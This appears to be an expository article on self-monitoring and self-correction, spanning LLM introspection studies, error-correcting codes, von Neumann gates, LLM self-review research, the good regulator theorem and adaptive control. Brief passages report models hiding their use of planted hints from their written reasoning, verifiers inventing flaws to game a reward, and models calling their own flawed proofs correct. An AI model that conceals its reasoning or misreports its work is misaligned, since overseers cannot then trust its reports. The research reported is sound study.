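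| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |
| Gemma 3 27B without the refusal pattern | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |

The results depend on wording. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving Llama 70B a document about introspection in language models reduced its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, while similar information helped a Qwen model.

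### An alarm or a self-representation?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in a strong sense requires a system not only to have privileged access to its state but also to represent that state *as* its own, much as a reflective program obtains descriptions of its values as well as using them. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large could detect injections reliably without any such representation.

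To test for a general alarm, the researchers injected nothing but used the prompt to tell models that they were obsessed with some concept. Llama 70B and a smaller Qwen model, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern of results, often classified these trials as injections. They could not distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injection even when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the options. The researchers could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models because outsiders cannot access those models' activations.

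A general alarm still counts as self-monitoring, since the controller that compares three thermometers and flags the odd one has nothing more. The experiment undermines the stronger claim that these models represent their own states as such, though not decisively. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor could register an odd state without knowing where it came from. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found components that influence whether a model reports an injection and others that influence which position in the text it reports. A single alarm could not do both, although a set of alarms, one for each position, might.

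### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the part of a model's activations that the model can report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they computed a pattern for each word that, averaged over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to output that word now or later. Only about 25 of these patterns are active at a time, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscientific theory that people are conscious of whatever the brain broadcasts to many of its processes at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache see several close similarities to the human case.

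Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. When they swapped the "soccer" pattern for "rugby", the model answered rugby. They also split the full pattern for each concept into a part made of these word patterns, which accounted for about 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the word part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while an equally large change to the remainder did so in 5%.

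Some of this follows from the method, which selects patterns by their effect on output. Words that the model uses but does not output are better evidence. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changes the answer to 6.

The model can also write fluently without using this workspace. When it was given a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace made it name the language as French, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked. Its report and its writing depended on different representations of the language, so a report can accurately reflect the workspace and still be wrong about the process that produces the text.

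A model's written reasoning can also be incomplete. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but usually left them out of their written reasoning.

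## Self-correction

Correcting an error takes two steps, detecting it and repairing it. The heating controller can do both with three thermometers. With only two, it could detect a disagreement but not determine which reading was wrong. The extra thermometers provide redundancy, which means storing, measuring or computing the same thing more than once and comparing the results. A system can also review a finished answer, which helps if checking an answer is easier than finding it, as with a sudoku.

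Checking can also do harm, because a false alarm may lead a system to change something that was right. Suppose a program answers 90% of questions correctly, and its review catches half of the wrong answers and fixes 40% of those. This adds 2 percentage points to its accuracy. If the review also flags 5% of the right answers and makes half of those wrong, it takes away 2.25 points, and the program would do better without the review. A more accurate program has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers that a review could make wrong.

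### Error-correcting codes

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that messages can cross a noisy channel with as few errors as one likes if the sender adds enough redundancy and stays below a certain rate. Richard Hamming, a colleague at Bell Labs, published a simple, practical code two years later.

Hamming's code adds three check digits to every four digits of a message. The check digits go in places 1, 2 and 4 of the seven. The first makes the number of 1s even across places 1, 3, 5 and 7, the second does the same across 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third across 4, 5, 6 and 7. The message 1011 becomes 0110011. If noise flips the fifth digit, the receiver gets 0110111 and finds an odd number of 1s in the first and third groups. The check digits of those groups are in places 1 and 4, which add up to 5, the place of the error. The method finds a flipped check digit in the same way.

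If noise flips both the fifth and sixth digits, the first two groups fail. The receiver then wrongly flips the third digit, leaving three errors instead of two. The code therefore works only when errors are rare and scattered. The receiver must also do this arithmetic correctly.

### Von Neumann's majority gate

Von Neumann (1952) dropped the assumption that the corrector is faultless in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956. He assumed instead that every part of the machine can fail, including the parts that correct the others.

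A majority gate has three inputs, each a 0 or a 1, and outputs whichever value at least two of them carry. Suppose the gate gives the opposite output with probability *e*. The three inputs should all carry the same value, but each is wrong with probability *h*, independently of the others. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3*h*²(1 − *h*) and all three with probability *h*³, so the majority is wrong with probability *m* = 3*h*² − 2*h*³. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails. Together these have probability (1 − *e*)*m* + *e*(1 − *m*), which equals

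*e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*h*² − 2*h*³).

If these gates feed more gates of the same kind, the formula applies again at each stage. With *e* = 0.01 and an initial error of 0.05, the error falls to 0.0171, then 0.0109, and then stays near 0.0103, barely above the gate's own fault rate. With *e* = 0.2, the error rises to 0.20, 0.26, 0.30 and towards 0.5, where the output is no better than chance.

To find where the error settles, set the output error equal to *h*. The value ½ always solves this equation, and dividing it out leaves

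(1 − 2*e*)*h*² − (1 − 2*e*)*h* + *e* = 0,

with the solutions *h* = ½(1 ± √((1 − 6*e*)/(1 − 2*e*))). These are real and different from ½ only if *e* is below 1/6. The error then settles at the lower one, which is about *e* + 3*e*² when *e* is small.

A machine has to correct errors throughout a long computation, because a single vote at the end would come too late. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, sets out a proof that each noisy gate passes on only a limited fraction of the information in its input. If each gate errs with probability *e* = 0.01, that fraction is at most 96%, so less than 2% of the information survives a chain of 100 gates, and no later gate can recreate the rest.

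The limit of 1/6 applies to gates that only restore a signal. The correct inputs to a gate that computes can differ, and when they do, a single wrong input may change the output. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) therefore distinguishes a "denoising threshold" from a "computation threshold". Von Neumann's first complete construction needs a fault rate *e* below 0.0073, so gates with a fault rate of 0.01 are too unreliable for it, although extra rounds of voting would relax this limit. The construction also roughly triples the number of gates for every layer of depth, so a circuit ten layers deep needs about 59,000 gates.

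Von Neumann's second construction carries each signal on a bundle of lines and reads the signal as the value that most of the lines carry. According to *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023), a circuit of *N* gates then grows only to the order of *N* log *N*. An output on a single line can never be more reliable than the last gate before it, and bundles also remove this limit.

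All of this depends on the faults being independent. If the three inputs branch off from one wire, they are right or wrong together. The majority is then wrong with probability *h*, and the vote only adds the gate's own faults, so the output error is *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*h*, which is more than *h* when *h* is below ½. Von Neumann's bundles therefore pass through a shuffle before each round of voting, so that lines from the same gate do not feed the same gate in the next round.

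Partial dependence is more common. Suppose the heating controller has three sensors that report whether a window is open, each wrong 5% of the time. If they fail independently, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time. If a fifth of each sensor's faults come from power dips that hit all three, the majority is wrong about 1.5% of the time, and adding more sensors on the same supply cannot bring that below 1%.

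### Gács's self-repairing automata

The bundles need long wires and a carefully planned layout. The computer scientist Peter Gács looked for a machine that needed neither. He used cellular automata, which are rows or grids of identical cells. Each cell repeatedly updates its state by a fixed rule that depends only on nearby cells. If every cell can fail at every step, stored information decays, and Gács (1986) concluded that the machine must actively maintain it. Running two computers side by side and comparing them occasionally is not enough, because both will probably have gone wrong between comparisons.

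In a single row of cells, even one stored digit is hard to repair. Suppose every cell should hold 0 but faults have produced a long stretch of 1s. A cell at the edge of the stretch has 0s on one side and 1s on the other, and local majority voting fails because nothing nearby shows which side is damaged.

Gács's *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* groups cells into blocks, each of which simulates one cell of a second automaton. Blocks of those simulated cells simulate a third automaton, and so on. A simulated cell suffers damage only if at least two separate faults occur close together in the block beneath it. If the probability of a fault is one in ten thousand, the probability of damage one level up is about one in a hundred million, and at the next level it is about the square of that. The higher levels can therefore restore information that a large burst of faults has wiped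 out below.

These levels exist only as patterns in the states of the lowest cells, so faults damage them too. Fragments of broken blocks erase themselves, and neighbouring blocks grow into the gap and rebuild what was there. For the hierarchy to continue forever, each automaton must simulate another that follows the same rule. *A reliable Turing machine* (2021) applies this approach to a single-tape machine and relates the method to the proof of Kleene's recursion theorem.

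Gács's construction refuted the conjecture that every noisy one-dimensional automaton eventually forgets its starting state. In this construction, faults can change a cell's state but not its rule, and they must be rare. Masumori, Sinapayen and Ikegami (2024) ran part of the design on a computer in *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton*. They describe it as stable against "any amount of noise", which overstates the theorem. Each correction also erases information and so gives off heat. Gács notes that a three-dimensional version could not grow to an arbitrary size, because every cell would need its own route for heat to escape.

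### Language models that review their answers

A language model that checks its own answer usually has no second copy to compare it with. But it still has the question, so unlike a noisy circuit, it has not lost the information it needs to find the error.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models can correct their own reasoning. They asked each model to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again. Accuracy fell for every model on nearly every test. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to fix a wrong one.

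Some of the earlier studies that reported large gains had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on the mathematics problems with that help, but fell to 74.7% after two rounds of review without it. Another reported gain, on a writing task, came from a poor first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in that prompt, first drafts scored 81.8 and review lowered the score to 75.1.

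In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues found that the models they tested generally struggled to find a mistake in a chain of reasoning but could often correct it once told where it was.

The first clear success came from training. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) first shows why the obvious method of imitating examples of successful corrections achieves little. The examples correct mistakes the model made before training, but training changes which mistakes it makes. The model also tends to learn to give its best answer first and leave it unchanged, which scores just as well on the training problems.

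SCoRe trains a model to correct its own answers in two stages. In the first, the model earns reward only for its second attempt, while a penalty keeps its first attempt close to what it would have written before training. In the second, both attempts earn reward, and the second attempt also earns a multiple of the difference between the two rewards, so the model gets a bonus for correcting a wrong answer and a heavy penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one. A program checks answers against the correct ones during training but not afterwards.

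| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | Huang and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | School mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | Huang and colleagues |
| Llama 2 70B | School mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | Huang and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Competition mathematics | 52.6% | 41.4% | Kumar and colleagues |
| The same with SCoRe | Competition mathematics | 60.0% | 64.4% | Kumar and colleagues |
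| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Programming | 53.7% | 56.7% | Kumar and colleagues |
| The same with SCoRe | Programming | 52.4% | 64.6% | Kumar and colleagues |

On mathematics problems, self-review lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. Most of this 15.6-point improvement came from spoiling fewer right answers. The share of problems on which review changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

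### Reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning, full of phrases such as "Wait, let me check", before they answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how much these checks help. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight models and marked each place where a candidate answer appeared. Over 90% of the reflections after the first candidate answer left it unchanged, and for most models under 2% corrected a wrong answer. This later text made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

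Some apparent corrections change only the format of an answer. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), the model DeepSeek-R1 fixed only five failed answers by checking them afterwards, and all five fixes were to formatting. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separated changes in content from changes that only let the grading program read the answer, and found that most large gains from self-correction then disappeared.

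These studies still miss some corrections. Kang and colleagues did not count those made before the first candidate answer, by which point a model may already have abandoned several bad approaches. According to *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), 22–35% of reasoning models' corrections start from a suspicion, before any explicit sign of an error, though many of these suspicions are unfounded. Other corrections never appear in the text. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted errors into the reasoning of R1 models on school mathematics problems. In 55–78% of cases, the models reached the right final answer but left the error in their visible reasoning. They corrected it openly in fewer than 6%.

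Models can now improve their answers on some tasks by reviewing them without outside feedback, even when prompting is the only method used to elicit the review. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports gains on puzzles, word games and tasks with explicit constraints, most consistently where answers are easy to check. Small models remain poor at both finding and correcting errors. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four open models struggled most to notice errors while writing, but they solved fewer than 40% of problems even when the error had been located for them.

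### Blind spots for one's own errors

A model that overlooks an error may lack the knowledge to recognise it or may fail to use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these cases by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of trials with the user's error and 20% with its own, Tsui calls this a blind spot of 75%, because the model failed to use three quarters of the ability it showed. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, and some did better with their own errors than with the user's.

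The blind spot seems to be more a habit than a gap in knowledge, since adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% on average. Tsui found that the texts used to train ordinary assistants rarely show anyone making a mistake and then correcting it, while those used to train reasoning models do so constantly. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples with such corrections reduced its blind spot on school mathematics from 97% to 35%, even though nearly all the examples came from other subjects.

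Putting an error in a user's message also gives the model a cue to check it, since people often send doubtful answers to have them checked. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tested nine models and found that they corrected an error more often when the conversation attributed it to a software tool. Inserted errors may also exaggerate the effect. When Tsui presented models with errors they had made and missed, but attributed them to the user, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. They may have been unable to recognise the rest.

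Hiding the author does not solve the problem either. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images in a fresh conversation, with no indication of who had written them. They were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the researchers allowed for lenient judges and for errors that fool everyone. This suggests that a model judging its own answer lacks the same knowledge it lacked when writing it, so changing the label or adding the word "Wait" would not help.

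Some errors are hard for any model to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote answers with 15 that checked them, and found that errors were harder to catch when a stronger model had written the answer. Weak models contradict themselves, while strong ones stay consistent with an early mistake through the rest of the solution. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did worst at finding errors in Gemini's mathematics. GPT-5 was better at criticising its own work, so Gemini's result may reflect how hard its errors are to find rather than a blind spot for its own work.

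### Models that grade their own proofs

A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, so a model that writes proofs needs a way to judge the argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a verifier, a model that lists the flaws in a proof and scores it 0, ½ or 1. They rewarded the verifier more the closer its score was to the one mathematicians had given the same proof.

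This left a loophole, because a verifier could give a bad proof the right score and invent the flaws. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example in which a verifier without special training correctly marked an answer of 54 as wrong, then argued in its feedback that 54 was right. To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a second checker to judge whether the flaws the verifier listed were real. When they included its judgement in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as measured by the second checker, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

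They then trained a model to write a proof and grade it in the same reply. Before this training, the model tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The new reward weighted the proof's score at 0.76 and the honesty of the self-assessment at 0.24. A worthless proof that the model calls perfect earns 0, the same proof with an accurate list of its flaws earns 0.24, and a perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model therefore does best by finding and fixing flaws before it replies.

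As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. In the last two rounds of training, the researchers replaced human scoring with many verifier reports on each proof, and used the second checker to confirm the flaws. For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, produced 64 reports on each, and kept revising the best until one proof passed all 64 checks or the model reached 16 rounds. According to human expert graders, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

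### Independence of the check

A natural explanation for these successes and failures is that correction works when the check fails independently of what it checks. In von Neumann's gates and Gács's automata, independence allows small error probabilities to multiply into much smaller ones. But independence is not sufficient, because gates with a fault rate of 0.2 can fail independently and still lose the signal.

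The claim also fits results from majority voting, in which a language model answers a question several times and the most common answer is chosen. Huang and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of school mathematics problems with one answer, 82.5% with three and 88.2% with nine. If each answer were independently 76.7% likely to be right, a majority of three would be right about 86% of the time and a majority of nine about 96%. The actual gains are smaller because the model repeatedly gets some problems wrong. When copies of the model debated instead, nine responses gave only 83.0%, possibly because the copies' errors are less independent when they read each other's answers.

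Repeated checking has the same weakness. Suppose a verifier accepts half of all wrong answers. If each wrong answer has an even chance of passing each check, fewer than one in a thousand will pass ten checks. If the verifier instead always catches the same half and always misses the rest, half will pass no matter how many checks are run. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models the cases in between, and compares its simplifications to von Neumann's. It argues that a verifier must be tested on the errors the answering model actually makes, because a verifier that is excellent at catching random errors can still miss the model's errors. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter model that checked its own solutions approved all 385 correct ones, but also 100 of the 115 wrong ones.

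Using a different model as the checker makes shared errors less likely but does not rule them out. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) cites evidence that panels of language models acting as judges make correlated errors, partly because their training overlaps.

DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that self-correction does not require a separate checker, since a single set of weights both wrote the proofs and checked them. Its 64 reports could all have missed the same flaw, but the problems it fully solved were those whose proofs passed every check, and on the others it usually identified the real gaps. Self-correction depends on how often the check misses the errors that actually occur. Training can lower that rate within one model, as it did here with the help of mathematicians' scores. The three contests had only 24 problems in total, too few to show how the model would do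 on errors that neither it nor its graders had learned to look for.

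## Self-regulation and stability

In ordinary self-regulation, a system adjusts itself by a fixed rule. The heating controller, for example, changes its power every ten minutes while its gain *K* stays the same. In adaptive regulation, the system also changes the rule, as when the nightly routine raises *K* after a cold day. The controller then has a fast loop that corrects the temperature and a slow loop that corrects the fast loop by changing *K*.

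The slow loop can make the fast one unstable, as the nightly routine does when it raises *K* above 1.9. A builder who knew that limit could program it in, but adaptation is most useful when the builder does not know how the house behaves and so does not know the limit.

### The homeostat

In the 1940s Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that searched for a stable rule by trial and error. It had four units, each with a magnet that could swing to either side. Each magnet responded to currents from all four units, including its own. Depending on the settings of these connections, the magnets either returned to the centre after a push or swung away until they hit their stops.

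Each of the four units had a stepping switch with 25 positions, which gave 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. According to Strix Research, a website that retells chapters of *Design for a Brain*, Ashby took the values at these positions from a published table of random numbers. The switches stepped only when a magnet strayed too far from the centre, so the machine kept changing its connections until a combination held all four magnets within limits.

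Ashby called such a system ultrastable. Ordinary feedback handles everyday disturbances. When it fails, the system makes what Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* calls "stepwise structural changes" until it has feedback that works. The builder does not have to foresee the fault. If someone reverses a connection and the magnets become unstable, the switches step until they find a combination that works with the reversal. The rule for stepping never changes, and Ashby later used a similar point to argue that no machine literally organises itself.

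An ultrastable heating controller could draw *K* at random from the 25 values 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 5.0, and draw again whenever the room temperature fails to stay between 15 and 25 °C. Eight of these values, from 0.4 to 1.8, work. The controller would need about three draws on average, provided it tried each value long enough to determine whether it worked.

The method scales badly because a failed combination doesn't show which setting to change. Suppose half of each unit's settings are good, and the machine is stable only when every unit has a good one. Four units then need 16 draws on average, but 100 units need about 10³⁰. At one draw per second, that would take far longer than the age of the universe. If each unit could keep a good setting while the others kept changing theirs, 100 units would need only about 200 draws in total, but this works only if the units affect each other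 weakly. In simulated homeostats, adding units lengthens the search, and removing connections shortens it.

### The good regulator theorem

A regulator with a model of its system could work out good settings instead of guessing them. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, argued that a model is necessary as well as useful. Their theorem has five premises:

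1. The system produces an event *S*, the regulator produces an action *R*, and the two together determine an outcome *Z*.
2. The events in *S* have fixed probabilities.
3. For each event in *S*, the regulator has fixed probabilities of taking each action.
4. The best regulators are those that minimise the entropy of *Z*, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is.
5. All the best regulators produce the same probabilities of outcomes. This premise only simplifies the proof.

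Suppose half of all days are cold and half are mild. On cold days the regulator always makes the house warm. On mild days it chooses with equal probability between an action that makes the house warm and one that leaves it cool. The house is then warm on 75% of days, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. If the regulator always chose the first action on mild days, the house would be warm every day and the entropy would be zero. In general, a regulator that mixes actions with different outcomes can lower the entropy by favouring the outcome that is already more common, so the best regulators never mix such actions. They may still mix actions with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity. The simplest of the best regulators takes one action for each event in the system.

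Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model because its actions are the system's events "seen through a mapping". But the mapping can be trivial. In a deep cellar that stays at the same temperature whatever the weather, a regulator that does nothing is optimal, so it counts as a model of the weather. The entropy criterion is also odd, because a house always at 5 °C scores as well as one always at 20 °C.

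Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the third premise gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system, so a regulator that merely copies its input to its output could qualify as a model. If the regulator has to infer the system's state from other data, the theorem shows only that it behaves *as if* it first worked out the state and then chose an action, not that any such calculation takes place inside it. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the result to regulators with incomplete information and to outcomes that are partly random, but this version also concerns only behaviour. A reader commenting on it objects that a room thermostat regulates well without modelling anything. The 1970 paper concentrates on regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance and dismisses regulation by error, which is what a thermostat does,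 as "primitive and demonstrably inferior".

### Later versions of the theorem

Control theory has a more precise result, the internal model principle of the 1970s. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, explains that in linear systems, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances, even when the system differs slightly from its description, must contain a copy of whatever generates them. The heating controller with *K* = 0.4 settles at 16 °C because it has nothing that can supply constant heat once the error is zero. Suppose it also adds a tenth of the current shortfall to a running total at each step and includes that total in its heating power. The total stops changing only at 20 °C, when it equals the 2 kilowatts of heat that the room loses. The running total is the "model" because it can stay constant, as the disturbance does.

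Ruffini's own theorem uses a looser definition, under which a regulator models the world if knowing the regulator's program shortens the shortest description of the world. Suppose the world's output takes at least 1,000 bits to describe without the regulator and 200 with it. Ruffini proves that the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator being the explanation halves for each bit by which the information they share falls below 800 bits. Ruffini concludes that good regulators very probably share a lot of information with their worlds. This does not follow, because there can be an enormous number of such pairs, which may be probable together even though each is improbable. For example, an off switch can silence a machine of any complexity while containing almost no information about it.

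Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, including thermostats. They list pairs of regulator and environment states that are all acceptable and lead only to one another. An observer can then interpret each regulator state as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it. For example, if a thermostat's heater is on only when the room is between 17 and 21 °C, "on" can be read as the belief that the temperature is in that range. The theorem shows that such beliefs always change consistently with what the regulator senses. Virgo and colleagues stress that the interpretation belongs to the observer and may be trivial, as with a doorstop, which has only one state and so one unchanging belief. They also show that when a system regulates its own internal state, the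 model is still of its environment, so self-regulation in this sense does not require a self-description.

Stronger conclusions require stronger demands on the regulator. In Wentworth's repair, the regulator receives some data, must store as little of it as possible, and is given its task only later. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the best regulator must store exactly the probability of each system state given the data, and can discard everything else.

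Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a related result for agents that do not have to be perfect. Suppose a controller might be in either of two houses whose thermometers both read 18 °C, but one house needs more heat and the other less. A controller that does well in both must remember something that tells them apart. If a wrong action loses 10 points and the controller always comes within 1 point of the best score, the probabilities of its memory states in the two houses can overlap by at most 20%, ignoring any discount for later rewards. This shows that the memory differs between the houses, but not that it contains a full model. To get a model of the immediate effects of actions, Yamin and colleagues also assume that the memory can predict the results of many small test tasks.

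In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) recovers a model from an agent's choices. Suppose a valve opens on 70% of attempts, and the agent must bet on whether it will open more than *k* times in 100 attempts, for every *k* from 0 to 100. A good agent switches its bet near *k* = 70, so anyone who sees its bets can estimate the probability. The agent only needs to bet well on average, and the estimate improves with more attempts. Good bets on a single attempt reveal little, and Nayebi gives this as the reason trivial regulators could satisfy the 1970 theorem. These results show that agents with many varied or long tasks need a model, but a heating controller with one task can work without one.

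### Adaptive control

Adaptive control is the branch of engineering that studies controllers which adjust their own settings, and it has the most developed theory of when they remain stable. Let *x* be a machine's deviation from its target, and suppose

*x*′ = *ax* + *u*,

where *x*′ is the rate at which *x* changes, *u* is the controller's push, and *a* is a constant that the designer does not know. If *a* is positive, the deviation grows by itself. The controller pushes back with *u* = −*kx*, so *x*′ = (*a* − *k*)*x*, and any fixed gain *k* above *a* would bring *x* to zero. Since *a* is unknown, the controller raises the gain for as long as there is a deviation, by the rule *k*′ = *gx*², where *g* is a positive constant that sets the speed of adaptation.

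To prove that this works, choose any number *k*\* greater than *a* and define

*V* = *x*²/2 + (*k* − *k*\*)²/(2*g*).

The rate of change of *V* is

*V*′ = *xx*′ + (*k* − *k*\*)*k*′/*g* = (*a* − *k*)*x*² + (*k* − *k*\*)*x*² = −(*k*\* − *a*)*x*².

This is never positive, so *V* never grows, and neither *x* nor *k* can increase without limit. *V* also cannot fall below zero, so the total of *x*² over all future time is finite. Since *x* changes at a limited speed, each return to a given size would add at least a fixed amount to that total. Only a limited number of such returns are possible, so *x* must approach zero. The gain only rises and has an upper limit, so it settles too. This method is named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, and Lavretsky (2024) teaches it in *Adaptive Control* as the basis of the subject.

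The number *k*\* appears only in the proof. The final gain is not an estimate of *a*, because it also depends on the starting point. Setting *k*\* = *a* makes *V* constant, so *x*² + (*k* − *a*)²/*g* keeps its starting value. If *a* = *g* = 1 and the system starts at *x* = 1 and *k* = 0, the deviation first grows to 1.41, then shrinks to zero as the gain settles at 2.41. If it starts at *x* = 2 instead, the gain settles at 3.24.

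### How the gain drifts

A constant disturbance *d*, such as a steady wind, changes the equation to *x*′ = (*a* − *k*)*x* + *d*. If the gain stopped rising at some value above *a*, the deviation would settle at *d*/(*k* − *a*), which is not zero, so the gain would rise again. The gain therefore never stops rising, and after a long time *t* it exceeds *a* by roughly the cube root of 3*gd*²*t*. This does no harm in this idealised machine, because the deviation keeps shrinking.

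Real machines also have delays. If the push arrives a tenth of a second after the measurement and *a* = 1, the loop is stable only for gains between 1 and about 15.1. Above that, the corrections come so late that they increase the oscillation. With *d* = 1 and *g* = 1, the gain reaches this limit after about 15 minutes. Until then the controller seems to be improving, since the deviation falls to about 0.07. Then the oscillations grow and raise the gain even faster, until the loop fails. Halving the disturbance only delays this to about an hour.

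By 1980 several groups had proved stability for much more general adaptive controllers. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985) that these proofs relied on an unrealistic assumption about how machines respond to fast signals. They simulated a simple machine with an extra, fast, well-damped response that the controller's design left out. With a constant target and a small oscillating disturbance, the output seemed to settle, but one of the gains drifted until the loop became unstable. A constant disturbance had the same effect. Every oscillating disturbance they tried with a constant target caused drift, and the time to failure was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size, as in the example above.

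They also found a faster kind of failure. At a frequency of 16.1 radians per second, the machine's response lagged half a cycle behind its input, so each correction reinforced the error. A target signal at that frequency made the system unstable, while a slightly larger one at 8 radians per second did not.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers should use the published algorithms only with a "safety net", such as a stable backup controller. In a commentary printed with the paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström pointed out that several practical systems already had some protection, which he summed up as "don't fit a model to bad data". These systems monitored whether the incoming signals were informative enough to learn from. If they were not, the systems added test signals or switched adaptation off.

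### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) explains that the controller monitored oscillations at frequencies where instability was likely. It lowered its gains when these became too strong and raised them otherwise, so the gains stayed as high as stability allowed. Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the two with fixed gains.

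On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance affected the X-15's controls during the climb. The aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael J. Adams, recovered from the spin into an upside-down dive, but the MH-96 adaptive flight control system then went into a sustained oscillation that prevented any further recovery. The aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet, and Adams died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the first and only aerospace accident to kill crew on a vehicle with such a system.

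Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight with an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface and reproduced most of the reported events, but not the recovery from the spin. With a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft completed the same flight safely. They conclude that such a controller would have made all 200 or so flights safe, but one simulated fault is far too little evidence for that. They also had no recorded data from the crash and worked from radio transcripts.

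Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, used reconstructed flight data to identify a wider set of causes. Failures in the electrical power, flight control and instruments affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft's motion, and the design of the cockpit displays and controls contributed. The accident shows that an adaptive controller can fail when a fault suddenly changes the machine it controls, but given this range of causes, it is poor evidence against adaptive control in general. It is also not an example of the one-way drift described above, because the MH-96 could lower its gains.

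### Remedies and their assumptions

The simplest remedy for drift is a limit on the gain. In the example with the delay, a limit of 10 keeps the loop stable and leaves a deviation of 0.11. The designer must know in advance that 10 is more than *a* and less than the highest gain the delay allows. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a refined form of this method, called projection, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to prove stability despite dynamics that the design leaves out.

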